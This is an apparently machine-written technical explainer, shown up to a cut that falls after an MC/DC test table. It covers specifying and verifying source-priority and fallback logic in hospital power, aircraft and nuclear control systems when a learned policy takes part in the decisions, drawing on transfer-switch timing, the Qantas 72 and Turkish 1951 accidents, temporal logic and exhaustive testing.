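# Verifying fallback and priority logic in control systems when the controller is a learned policy

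## Background: sources, priorities, fallbacks and learned policies

Many control systems have more than one way of doing the same job. A hospital can draw electricity from the public grid, a battery or a diesel generator. An airliner carries several sensors that measure the same quantity, and some cars run two driving programs side by side. Fallback and priority logic is the part of such a system that ranks the alternatives, picks one at each moment and switches to another when the preferred one fails. Engineers usually build it from fixed rules, which they can write down in full and check. Checking is harder when a policy trained from data makes some of the decisions, because such a policy has no written rules.

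### The automatic transfer switch

An automatic transfer switch connects a building's electrical load to one of two supplies, typically the grid or a standby generator. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Diagnosing, resolving ATS timing issues*, a trade article by two engineers who design hospital power systems, breaks the switch's cycle into seven steps. The switch senses that grid power has failed, signals the generator to start, senses that generator power is available, and moves the load across. Later it senses that the grid has returned, moves the load back, and signals the generator to stop.

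Much of the difficulty lies in the delays between those steps. *Welsh Health Technical Memorandum 06-01* (2018), NHS Wales' design guidance for Welsh hospitals, gives figures for these delays. A detector normally waits 0.5 to 6 seconds before treating low voltage as an outage, because the grid can dip and recover by itself. The generator then has up to 15 seconds to start and take the load, and its circuit breaker closes only when voltage and frequency reach 95% of nominal. After the grid returns, the load stays on the generator for at least five more minutes, since automatic reclosing devices on the network can cause several outages in a row. The engine then runs without load for perhaps ten minutes to cool.

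American rules are tighter at the start of the cycle, requiring life-safety and critical loads to have power again within 10 seconds of losing the grid. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, a single generator takes 5 to 7 seconds to start. If the controller waits two seconds at the beginning to ignore brief dips and two more before transferring the load, the total can reach 11 seconds and break the rule, even though both delays are within the typical range of settings.

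A *source* is anything a system can select to do a job: a power supply, a sensor, or a controller issuing commands. The *priority order* determines which valid source the system uses when several are available. A *validity condition* is a test a source must pass before the system may select it, such as the voltage test on the grid. The *selector* is the component that picks one source at each moment, and the *fallback* is the source that takes over when the preferred one fails its test. The switch drops the grid after a few seconds of bad voltage but returns to it only after minutes of good voltage. Engineers call this asymmetry *hysteresis*, and it stops the load from switching rapidly back and forth between supplies.

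### The same pattern in aircraft and vehicles

The Airbus A330 selects among measurements in much the same way. Three independent units supply its flight control computers with the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the computers compare the three values and use the average of the first two if all are valid and consistent. If either of those two deviates significantly from the others, the computers use a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. Like a strict ranking, this rule has a validity test, a preferred choice and a fallback, but its preferred choice is an average of two sources.

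On 7 October 2008, one of the three units on Qantas flight 72 began sending the computers false spikes marked as valid data. The rule could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers pitched the aircraft down from level flight at 37,000 feet. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The rule used no machine learning and was short enough to state in a paragraph.

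In cars, the sources can be whole driving programs. NVIDIA, whose software runs in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, describes a trained "end-to-end" program that does the core driving and a parallel program of conventional design that adds redundancy and safety limits. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the conventional program safety-certified. According to a January 2026 report by the analyst firm Constellation Research, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang said the full system includes the trained driving model Alpamayo, a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving software. The evaluator sounds like a selector between two controllers, but these descriptions are NVIDIA's own claims, and its launch announcement doesn't include a rule for when one program overrides the other.

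### A hospital with three supplies

For example, a hospital might have a critical load of 500 kW, made up of operating theatres, intensive care and the services that support them. The grid, a battery and a diesel generator can each carry this load, in that order of priority. The grid comes first because it can normally carry the load for as long as needed. The battery comes second because it can take over almost at once. The diesel generator comes last because it needs time to start, although it can then run for as long as it has fuel.

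The battery is needed for clinical equipment that cannot wait for a generator. In the grading that NHS Wales uses, general patient care can tolerate an interruption of up to 15 seconds, which a generator can meet. Where loss of supply threatens life, power must return within 0.5 seconds, or not be interrupted at all if the equipment would not resume by itself. Some medical devices go into standby or return to default alarm settings after a half-second interruption, and staff may not notice straight away.

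Hospital batteries typically last 5 to 30 minutes, and standby generators need 10 to 15 seconds to come online, according to IHEEM, a professional institute for healthcare engineers. A 500 kW load draws about 2 kWh from the battery in 15 seconds and 250 kWh in 30 minutes. Usually, the generator takes over from the battery as soon as it is ready. In the example, the battery instead carries the critical load until its charge falls to a set floor, and the diesel generator must be running before that point.

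Now suppose the hospital brings in a learned policy to cut its energy bill. The policy can charge the battery when electricity is cheap. When electricity is expensive, it can use the battery to power the laundry and the offices, or sell the energy to the grid, while the grid still supplies the critical load. This saves money without breaking the priority order. But it also uses up stored energy that the theatres would need if the grid failed that evening, when a full battery could supply half an hour of life support.

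### What a learned policy is, and why operators want one

A *controller* is a device or program that reads measurements and issues commands. The *state* of a system is the set of facts about it at a given moment that affect what happens next. *PowerZooJax (2026)*, a set of simulated power systems for training and comparing policies, includes a data centre with solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a grid connection, a setup similar to the hospital's. Its description of the data centre's state includes the battery's charge, the spare diesel capacity, the present load and the load left after solar power. A *policy* is a mapping from such observations to actions. A *learned policy* is produced by training, usually as a neural network, so its behaviour depends on many numerical weights and not on written rules.

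A policy's actions may not directly determine what the equipment does. In the data-centre simulation, the policy outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the diesel generator, but the simulator treats this number as a soft preference. The simulator sets the generator's output last, after the computing workload, cooling and battery decisions have taken effect. Verifying such a system therefore requires checking the policy together with the layer that interprets its actions.

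Training by reward, or *reinforcement learning*, works by trial and scoring. The policy controls a simulated system for some period, a formula gives each step a score, and a training program adjusts the weights so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. This happens over and over. *Gym4ReaL (2025)*, another collection of test problems, has a simple version in which the policy manages one battery over a period of T steps. The quantity to maximise is the total

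$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_{\text{trad}}(a_t) + r_{\text{deg}}(a_t) \right)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step t, $r_{\text{trad}}$ is the money gained or spent in trading energy with the market, and $r_{\text{deg}}$ is a negative number for wear on the battery. Neither term gives credit for charge held back against an outage. A policy that scores very well on this sum could therefore leave the hospital's battery empty every evening.

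Designers can put priorities into the score by weighting each type of load. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management (2025)* gives essential load 3.5 times the weight of business load, and business load twice the weight of agricultural load. But weights allow trade-offs that a strict priority order would forbid. If the score simply adds up the weighted shortfalls, losing 4 kWh of business load is penalized more than losing 1 kWh of essential load, so a policy that follows the score will sacrifice the essential load.

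Operators accept this because fixed rules miss possible savings. *AutoGrid AI* (2025) compared a learned policy with a rule-based controller for a small local network, or *microgrid*, of 30 buildings at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Over a one-month test, the rules cost 24,024 Canadian dollars and the learned policy 23,156, a saving of about 3.6%. The policy also cost less than a baseline described as optimal, at 23,829 dollars, which is a reason for caution because nothing can beat a true optimum of the same problem under the same constraints. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and Restelli, 2025) also reports better results than rule-based methods, using a policy trained on past production, consumption and prices, with a simulated battery that wears out.

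*AutoGrid AI* calls its policy more robust because the microgrid ran disconnected from the grid for 10.34% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the rules. Disconnecting at a convenient hour doesn't show that the microgrid could survive a disconnection at a bad one. The data-centre task in *PowerZooJax* is closer to the hospital's problem, since it simulates outages and counts any shortfall in supply as a separate cost with a hard limit.

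### Three places for a learned policy

What has to be verified depends on where in the system the learned policy sits.

**The learned policy can be one of the ranked controllers.** In the hospital, the learned policy decides when the battery charges and discharges, and a conventional program with fixed rules ranks below it. A fixed selector hands control to the conventional program when the learned policy misbehaves. The proof must then show that the selector intervenes early enough and that the conventional program can keep 500 kW flowing from whatever condition the policy leaves behind, but it need not show that the policy always acts well. Even a perfect fallback will leave the operating theatres without power for several seconds if it takes over with an empty battery and a cold diesel engine. The standard design for this case is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a verified switch can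 take control away from an unverified controller.

When the policy is the **selector**, it reads the voltages, the battery's charge, the load and perhaps the electricity price, then chooses grid, battery or diesel for the critical load. The requirement therefore applies to the policy's own outputs. In every possible state, including combinations that never came up in training, the policy must choose the highest-ranked valid source, and it must not switch back and forth too quickly. A policy trained to reduce cost may well learn to run the theatres from the battery whenever grid power is expensive, which saves money and is usually harmless but violates the priority order.

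**Learned validity check.** A fixed rule still chooses the source, but a learned model supplies one of the facts the rule relies on. For example, the model might use engine temperature, starter-battery voltage and past test results to predict whether the diesel generator would start if called. NHS Wales lists flat batteries, failed heaters and inadequate testing on the real site load among the common causes of generator failure, so these inputs could reveal real problems. The verifier has to establish how often the model passes a generator that would fail and how often it rejects a good one. This is hard to prove because no formula defines "will start" in terms of sensor readings, and the only way to find out is to try starting the generator. If the model is wrong, the selector can follow the priority order correctly and still choose a generator that won't start. Flight 72 had a similar problem,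 in which false readings were marked as valid.

A single network can fill two of these roles, for example by choosing a source and estimating its fitness in one step. It must then meet the requirements of both roles, and an error in the estimate becomes hard to distinguish from an error in the choice.

### Specification, verification and monitoring

A *specification* is a statement of what the system should do. For the hospital, one requirement might be that if the grid fails while the battery's charge is above the floor, the battery carries the critical load within 0.5 seconds. *Verification* means showing that the design meets the specification, normally before the system enters service. A test does this for chosen cases, and a proof does it for every case that a mathematical model of the design allows. *Monitoring* means checking during operation whether the relevant conditions currently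 hold, and the component that does this is a *monitor*.

Flight 72 shows how separate these activities are. The aircraft's designers carried out peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s, but none exposed the weakness. The ATSB concluded that the manufacturer's design and verification work had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. That unit had built-in tests for almost every expected problem but none for this fault, so monitoring missed it too. More verification against the same list of expected faults would not have helped, because this fault was not on it.

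Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the complete system behaves correctly or fails safely. They add that even a formally proved property of the model has practical value only when someone connects it to a system requirement. They are writing about large general-purpose models in vehicles and robots, but the point also applies to a small neural network in a plant room. For example, a proof that the hospital's policy never commands more than 500 kW from the battery does not establish that the battery has any charge.

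American hospital rules already require all three activities where a microgrid provides emergency power. CMS's *Categorical Waiver* (2023), a memo from the federal agency that runs Medicare, permits such systems on conditions taken from the national fire and electrical codes. The microgrid must follow the facility's emergency operations plan. A written commissioning plan must provide a way to verify that the system, its controls and its safety systems work as designed. The control system must display which sources are running and how much power each provides, and staff must have manual controls in case it fails. The control system's "intelligence and memory" may not depend on anything off-site, which seems to rule out a policy that runs on a remote server.

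The hospital must repeat the commissioning every five years, or sooner if the system's configuration changes. The memo does not mention learned policies, so it is unclear whether retraining one counts as a configuration change. This question hardly arises for a fixed transfer switch, but a policy that its supplier retrains every month on new electricity prices could behave differently each time, even if the wiring, sources and written priority order stay the same.

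## Specifying the priority rule

### The selection formula

Engineers can check a priority order once they have written it as a formula. Number the sources 1 to n in order of preference, and let $v_i(t)$ equal 1 if source i passes its validity condition at time t and 0 if it fails. The selector's choice is then

$$s(t) = \min\{\, i : v_i(t) = 1 \,\}$$

which is the lowest-numbered valid source. In the hospital, the grid is source 1, the battery source 2 and the diesel generator source 3. Each can be valid or invalid, so there are eight combinations. The grid carries the critical load in four of them, the battery in two and the diesel in one. In the eighth combination no source is valid, and the formula gives no answer because the set is empty.

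The formula would also never start the diesel generator, because it chooses only among valid sources, and a stopped generator produces no voltage and so doesn't count as valid. The rule must issue start commands as well as choose a source, and it must issue them early enough for the generator to be ready when it is needed.

The formula also doesn't account for time or memory. It responds immediately to every change in $v_i$, however brief, and allows a source that has just failed to be used again as soon as it passes its test.

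### Why one voltage threshold is not enough

Suppose the grid counts as valid when its voltage is at least 90% of nominal, and a distant fault makes the voltage waver for twelve seconds. The table shows which source the selector would choose each second, first with this single threshold and then with two, where the selector leaves the grid if the voltage drops below 85% and returns once it is at least 95%. G is the grid and B is the battery. We ignore delays for now.

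| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage (% of nominal) | 97 | 91 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 88 | 91 | 94 | 96 |
| One threshold (90%) | G | G | B | G | B | G | B | B | B | G | G | G |
| Two thresholds (85%, 95%) | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | B | B | B | B | G |

With one threshold the load moves six times in twelve seconds. With two it moves twice. The gap between the thresholds is the hysteresis, and it works as long as it is wider than the swings in voltage. A supply that swung between 84% and 96% would defeat it, which is why transfer switches also wait, with a *detection delay* before they drop a supply and a *return delay* before they go back to it. The grid's validity condition with all three features is

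$$v_1(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the voltage was below 85\% throughout the last 0.1 s} \\ 1 & \text{if it was at least 95\% throughout the last 300 s} \\ \text{its previous value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last line makes the selector's choice depend on which source is already in use. In the table, the voltage is 91% at seconds 4 and 10, but the two-threshold rule selects the grid at second 4 and the battery at second 10. A learned policy that observes only the present voltage can't reproduce this rule, however long it trains. The policy must also observe the source in use, or enough past readings to infer it.

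Some designers use a dwell time, which keeps the system on each source for a minimum period, instead of a return delay. The dwell time should apply only to transfers up the ranking. If it also applied to transfers down, the selector would have to keep the operating theatres on a dead supply until the period ended.

### Latches, overrides and the empty case

A *latch* is a stored mark that keeps a failed source out of the selection until somebody resets it, even if the source seems to have recovered. Some failures should not set a latch. Grid outages are common and usually end without any action by the hospital, so latching the grid would keep the building on its diesel generator after grid power returned. A latch makes more sense for an engine that has failed to start three times, because it probably has a fault that a fourth attempt won't fix. On Qantas flight 72, a latch at the first spike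 would have kept the later spikes out, but the same latch would also exclude a healthy sensor after one harmless glitch.

Staff also need a way to choose a source by hand, and the specification must state what a manual choice overrides. A reasonable rule lets it override the priority order, so that staff can step in when the automatic logic is wrong, but not a latch, so that a tired technician can't simply connect the theatres to a broken generator. The technician must first reset the latch as a separate step. The rule must also end the override if the chosen source fails.

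When no source meets its validity conditions, the designer has to decide which conditions are for safety and which are only for convenience. The five-minute return delay is for convenience. If the grid comes back while every other source is dead, waiting five minutes would only prolong the outage. The controller can also ignore a charge floor that holds part of the battery in reserve, since the reserve is meant for emergencies with no other supply.

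### The hospital's rule as a table

Two tables give the full rule for the hospital. The battery holds 250 kWh when full. The five-minute return delay and the 95% test on the generator follow NHS Wales' guidance, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Source | Becomes invalid when | Becomes valid again when | Latches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grid | Voltage is below 85% for 0.1 s | Voltage is at least 95% for five minutes | Nothing |
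| 2. Battery | Charge falls to 50 kWh, or its output fails | The grid is valid and charge is above 100 kWh | Loss of output or an internal fault |
| 3. Diesel | Voltage is below 90% for 2 s, or the engine stops | Voltage and frequency are at least 95% | Three failed starts, or a shutdown on a fault |

The selector then works down the following list and applies the first row that fits.

| Situation | Selected source | Other action |
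|---|---|---|
| Staff have chosen a source that is live and not latched | The chosen source | Show a warning while the override lasts |
| Grid valid | Grid | Recharge the battery; let the diesel cool and stop |
| Battery valid | Battery | Start the diesel once charge is 100 kWh or less |
| Diesel valid | Diesel | Alert staff that the battery is low or faulty |
| None valid, but grid voltage is at least 95% | Grid, without the five-minute wait | Sound the alarm |
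| None valid, grid still out, battery has charge and no latch | Battery, below its floor | Start the diesel, sound the alarm |
| Anything else | None | Start the diesel unless it is latched; staff follow the emergency plan |

The battery's return condition includes the grid because a threshold on charge alone would cause the same repeated switching as a threshold on voltage. During a long outage, the diesel might recharge the battery to just above 50 kWh. The battery would then become valid, outrank the diesel, take the load, drop back to 50 kWh within seconds and return the load to the diesel.

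### Four properties to check

**Every case is covered.** The final row catches whatever the others miss, so the selector always has an instruction. The validity conditions must also cover every case, and the grid's condition does not. If the voltage sensor stops reporting, the voltage is neither below 85% nor above 95%, so $v_1$ keeps its previous value indefinitely and the selector goes on treating the grid as sound. Counting a missing reading as zero volts fixes this. A broken sensor will then drain the battery and start the diesel even when the grid is sound, which wastes fuel but keeps the theatres powered.

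**Exactly one source is selected.** The rule works down a list and stops at the first match, so it can produce only one result, either a source or an explicit "none". The switches, however, take time to move. If the old switch opens before the new one closes, the load may have no supply in between. If the new switch closes first, two unsynchronised supplies may be connected together. The specification must therefore also require that the switches connect at most one source to the load at a time, unless the sources are synchronised.

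**Transfer time is bounded.** If the switch takes 0.1 seconds to operate, moving from grid to battery takes 0.2 seconds including detection, which is within the half-second limit for life-threatening loads. The move from battery to diesel can take longer. At 500 kW, the battery takes six minutes to fall from 100 to 50 kWh, and the engine takes about 15 seconds to start, so there is time for three start attempts. Neither figure holds if the battery is empty or faulty when the grid fails. The theatres then have no power until the engine starts from cold, and no setting in the table can shorten that delay.

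**A latched source stays out.** The table satisfies this property only because the override row excludes latched sources. An earlier draft that let staff select any source would have violated it, and a reader could easily have missed the error because the override and the latch appear in different tables.

### Writing the properties in temporal logic

Words like "within" and "until" are precise enough for a table, but a program that searches for violations needs the exact meanings that temporal logic gives them. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) uses signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities such as voltage. Its main operators are $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$, which requires a condition to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$ from now, and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$, which requires it to hold at some moment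 in that interval. Without a subscript, the interval starts now and has no end. $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold until $\psi$ does.

Let p mean that the critical load has power, and q that the battery has charge and no fault. The half-second limit becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\neg p \wedge q) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\; p\big)$$

or, at every moment, if the load has no power although the battery is fit, power returns within half a second. This looks right but is too weak. A supply that flickered on for an instant every 0.4 seconds would satisfy it, while being useless to a ventilator. A better version requires the power to stay on for ten seconds once it returns:

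$$\mathbf{G}\big((\neg p \wedge q) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,10]}\; p\big)$$

The formula may now be too strong, because it also fails if the battery breaks down five seconds after taking the load, which no selector could prevent. The usual solution is a *contract*, which pairs assumptions about the system's surroundings with guarantees about the system. The system must meet the guarantees only while the assumptions hold. Here, one assumption would be that a battery doesn't break down within ten seconds of taking the load.

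For the latch, let $\ell$ mark the moment when the selector drops a failed diesel, r a reset by staff, and d the selection of the diesel. The property is

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\ell \rightarrow (\mathbf{G}\,\neg d) \vee (\neg d\;\mathbf{U}\; r)\big)$$

The first alternative, that the diesel stays out for good, is needed because "until" in this logic requires the reset to happen eventually. Without this alternative, the selector would violate its specification whenever staff decided to scrap the engine.

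The logic gives a margin as well as a pass or fail verdict. For the requirement that charge never falls below 50 kWh, the margin is the lowest recorded charge minus 50 kWh. A day with a minimum of 62 kWh passes by 12 kWh, and a day with a minimum of 45 kWh fails by 5 kWh. A monitor can detect a shrinking margin before the requirement is violated, and a training program can use the margin as part of a reward.

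### A specification that no controller can meet

The requirements in a specification can each be sensible but impossible to satisfy together. In the hospital example, NHS Wales' normal range for a generator's detection delay starts at 0.5 seconds. The same delay before switching to the battery would use up the whole half-second limit before the switch began to move. No selector could satisfy both the delay and the limit, so the table gives the battery a much shorter delay. A specification is *realizable* if some controller can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do within the stated assumptions.

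The conflict is harder to see when it involves several components. Ghosh and colleagues examined a simplified power system for a passenger aircraft. Two generators feed the left and right sides, and electrically operated switches called contactors can reroute the power. If the right generator fails, the controller must use the left generator to supply the right-hand direct-current bus, the distribution point for essential equipment. The bus must not be without power for more than 100 milliseconds. The contactors can take up to 80 milliseconds to open or close, and the two generators must never be connected to each other.

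Either delay alone would fit within the limit. But the controller can't close the contactor that connects the left generator until it has confirmed that the failed generator's contactor is open, so the delays add up. In the worst case, the bus has no power for 80 + 80 = 160 milliseconds.

The researchers found this case with an automatic search that alternates between two steps. The first step fixes a plan of control actions and looks for a combination of contactor delays that makes it fail. The second looks for a plan that works under every harmful combination found so far. The specification is realizable if the first step finds no harmful delays, and unrealizable if the second finds no plan. On some problems the search could run forever, so the researchers cap the number of rounds. A search that reaches the cap does not determine whether the specification is realizable. For the aircraft,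 the search finished in 326 seconds and returned a counterexample in which every contactor was at its slowest.

The same program then computed two repairs. Either each contactor must act within 40 milliseconds, which brings the total to 80, or the bus must tolerate 160 milliseconds without power. These repairs require faster contactors or hardier equipment, and neither better software nor more training can close the gap. A team that trained a policy against the original specification would see it repeatedly miss the limit, and might well blame the training.

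Automatic repairs can be unrealistic, though, so someone needs to check them. In another of the study's cases, a self-driving car turning left got stuck in a junction when the light turned red. The program made the turn feasible by raising the car's permitted acceleration from 1 to 11.903. In metres per second squared, that is more than the acceleration due to gravity and beyond most road cars. The repaired specification was consistent, but the designers probably didn't have a car that could meet it.

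### Ranking commands in a nuclear plant

The hospital's rule ranks sources, and nuclear plants have to rank commands because several control systems may send conflicting ones to the same pump or valve. *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), staff guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers the *priority module* that resolves these conflicts. The module receives commands from safety systems and ordinary control systems, and passes the one with the highest priority to the equipment.

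The priority ranking depends on both what a command does and where it comes from. A safety-related command that moves a component to its safe state overrides every other command. A command that only cancels a safe-state command ranks lower, even when it comes from a safety system. Once a protective action has begun, the priority module must also prevent anything outside its own safety division (one of the plant's separate, redundant sets of safety equipment) from interrupting it. An ordinary workstation may operate safety equipment only through a priority module, and may not affect that equipment while it is performing its safety function.

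A learned policy that cuts a hospital's energy bill would naturally have the same priority as an ordinary workstation. It could request that the battery discharge, but any command that kept the critical load supplied would override that request.

This ranking depends on there being a safe state, but the guidance describes an isolation valve that has none. The valve is where an auxiliary feedwater line enters the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. It has to be open in some accidents, because auxiliary feedwater removes heat when the normal supply fails, and closed in others, to seal the containment. If one safety system orders it open and another orders it shut, the rule "safe-state commands win" does not determine which command takes priority.

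The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leaves this question open in its guidance, treating the choice as a matter of plant design. It asks the applicant to explain the proposed ranking in detail and tells its reviewer to refer the explanation to experts on the plant's systems. The applicant must still show that the module applies the chosen ranking correctly, partly by exhaustive testing. This division of labour is sensible because testing can establish that the module obeys its ranking, but only someone who understands the accidents can judge whether the ranking is right.

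In a hospital, the switch that connects the battery should be closed during a grid failure and open during a fire in the battery room. If both happen at once, the correct position may depend on whether the diesel generator is already running. The specification has to include that condition, because a trained policy would otherwise choose whichever position happened to score higher.

The wording of the ranking rule and the valve case is the same in the first issue of the guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), and the 2009 revision. The Commission's *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, a status list last reviewed in October 2023, marks the guidance as closed and incorporated into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152. The Commission's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of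 Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the notice announcing that revision, describes one acceptable approach and states that plant operators need not follow it.

Revision 4 endorses, with exceptions, a 2016 IEEE standard. In the February 2023 draft of the revision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers readers to a clause of that standard for priority functions instead of restating the ranking or the valve case. It also asks applicants to analyse the new hazards that arise when a priority function links safety equipment to ordinary equipment.

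Under the draft, safety systems should also be *predictable*, meaning that known relationships between system states and required responses determine the output, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A neural network with frozen weights and no random element can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The requirement for known relationships is harder to meet, because in a trained selector they are spread over thousands of weights, while the hospital's fit into two tables.

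### Valid is not the same as correct

Every rule so far relies on $v_i$, the result of a test. The test is a proxy for whether the source is fit for use, which nobody can observe directly. On 25 February 2009, the test result did not match the source's actual fitness on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, used the left altimeter by default and switched to the right one only if the left system detected an error in itself. This is the selection formula with two sources. During the approach, the left altimeter read −8 feet while the aircraft was at around 2,000 feet. The left system marked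 the reading as correct, so $v_1$ stayed at 1 and the autothrottle never switched to the right altimeter, which was working.

The autothrottle received a height of −8 feet, switched to a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing, and cut the engines to idle. The autopilot in use took its height from the right-hand altimeter, so it kept the aircraft on the approach path and raised the nose as the speed fell. The pilots had selected 144 knots, but the speed was down to roughly 107 knots when the stall warning went off at about 460 feet above the ground. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and immediately pulled them back. Full power came nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover from about 350 feet. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured.

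The Dutch Safety Board blames the crew as well as the altimeter. The crew failed to monitor the speed, continued an approach they should have abandoned, and did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. The selection rule, however, worked as designed. It covered the case, chose exactly one source and followed the ranking, so a proof that the autothrottle followed its priority order would have succeeded on this aircraft.

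The crew had noticed the fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet, the first officer's showed the correct height, and the safety pilot, who was observing a training flight, remarked on a radio altimeter failure. Their manuals did not explain how a faulty left altimeter would affect the other automatic systems. After the accident, the investigators asked Boeing whether a precaution for altimeters that were out of order before departure should also apply in flight. Boeing replied in part that if one system failed in the air, the other would take over, but this is true only of failures the system detects. Boeing had discussed two earlier cases in 2004, in which wrong readings triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and had concluded that the pilots would have enough warning to step in.

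A stricter validity condition could have caught the error. Comparing the two altimeters would have revealed a large disagreement but not which one was wrong. Comparing both with the height calculated from air pressure would probably have shown which one was. However, each added test will sometimes reject a healthy source, and a rule that rejects sources too readily can leave the system with none.

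The hospital's tables have the same weakness. Suppose the battery's gauge reads 200 kWh when the cells hold only 20. If the grid fails, the selector correctly chooses the battery, which lasts 2 minutes and 24 seconds. By then the reading has dropped only to about 180 kWh, well above the 100 kWh at which the diesel should start, so the theatres lose power before the diesel has started. One remedy is to start the diesel after a minute on battery power, whatever the gauge reads. A clock is much less likely to be wrong than a charge estimate, and it won't be wrong for the same reason.

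## Testing and proving conventional switching logic

Once engineers have written a priority rule, they must show that the finished selector follows it. For fixed logic, they can test every case, test a chosen subset, use a computer to search a model of the logic, or prove a theorem about it. In practice they combine these methods, because each can miss errors that another would catch.

### Testing every case

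The strictest kind of test comes from nuclear power. *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2007), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on ranking commands to pumps and valves, defines "100% testing" as applying every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states, and checking all the outputs each time.

The sequence of inputs matters if the response to an input depends on what happened before. An applicant who considers it impractical to test every sequence must list the omitted tests, justify leaving them out, and show that the remaining tests still give adequate assurance. Some omissions are easy to justify, such as ignoring an unused input that the circuit holds permanently at true or false. If a program generates the tests, someone must verify the sequences and results by hand.

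A simplified selector for the hospital has five yes-or-no inputs: whether the grid, the battery and the diesel are each valid, whether the engine has just failed to start, and whether staff have pressed reset. These give $2^5 = 32$ combinations, which a tester could run in seconds. But the selector also has memory, because three failed starts latch the diesel, so testing must cover sequences of inputs too. There are $32^k$ possible sequences of k steps, and the table shows how long a test rig would need to run them all at one millisecond per step.

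| Steps in the sequence | Number of sequences | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 70 minutes |
| 6 | 1,073,741,824 | 75 days |
| 8 | about 1.1 trillion | 279 years |

Four steps are enough to latch the diesel out and check that it stays out. Checking that the latch works a second time takes eight: three failed starts, a reset, three more failed starts, and a final step to see whether the diesel is excluded. Checking the results by hand is already impractical at four steps, because one person spending ten seconds on each sequence would need about 73 forty-hour weeks.

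### Where exhaustive testing stops being practical

Two American national laboratories have examined this problem, and neither gives a size limit for full testing. In *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Thomas and Scarola (2018) of Idaho National Laboratory judged that full testing would probably work only for devices with very few inputs and very few functions that depend on stored states. They know of at least one nuclear project that considered full testing and found it impractical, and write that the method has never proven practical even for a small digital device. They propose research into merging combinations that lead to the same state or that can't affect the safety function, but don't promise that this will make full testing feasible.

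Yet regulators have accepted devices on the basis of "100% testing", a phrase that people use in different ways, as Muhlheim and Wood (2016) explain in the Oak Ridge report *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures*. For one reactor design, the applicant promised "100 percent combinatorial testing" of its priority modules, and the regulator's staff then agreed that the safety analysis need not assume a software fault shared by all the modules. In another case, Westinghouse tested a chip with 225,000 input patterns, which exercised all of its functions and 99.8% of its internal nodes. Neither is the same as running every sequence, so the Idaho judgement can still be right.

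Muhlheim and Wood also argue that even complete testing would not show software to be error-free, because the tests compare the device with its specification. They quote a National Academies study that attributes only a tiny proportion of software failures to coding errors. By far the largest class comes from mistakes in working out and recording requirements, according to the study.

Testers can save effort by covering the combinations within small groups of inputs instead of every combination of all inputs. In *t-way testing*, every possible setting of every group of t inputs appears in at least one test. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight well-chosen tests cover every setting of every pair. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that in multiple studies, tests covering groups of four to six inputs found every fault that exhaustive testing found, though it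 adds that this is not guaranteed.

The hospital's latch could be an exception. A four-step sequence with five inputs per step has 20 inputs in total. If a programming error made the selector ignore its latch, a test would reveal the error only if it included failed starts at steps 1, 2 and 3, followed at step 4 by an invalid grid, an invalid battery, a valid diesel and no reset. That requires seven specific settings in the same test, so tests that cover every combination of six could miss the error.

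### Structural coverage

Testers can also measure how much of the program their tests cover. The simplest measure, *statement coverage*, is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) is stricter and requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The aviation software standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical programs.

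In the hospital, the selector should choose the diesel if the grid is invalid, the battery is invalid, the diesel is valid and there is no latch. These four conditions have 16 combinations, but five tests achieve full MC/DC:

| Test | Grid valid | Battery valid | Diesel valid | Latched | Diesel selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
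| 4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

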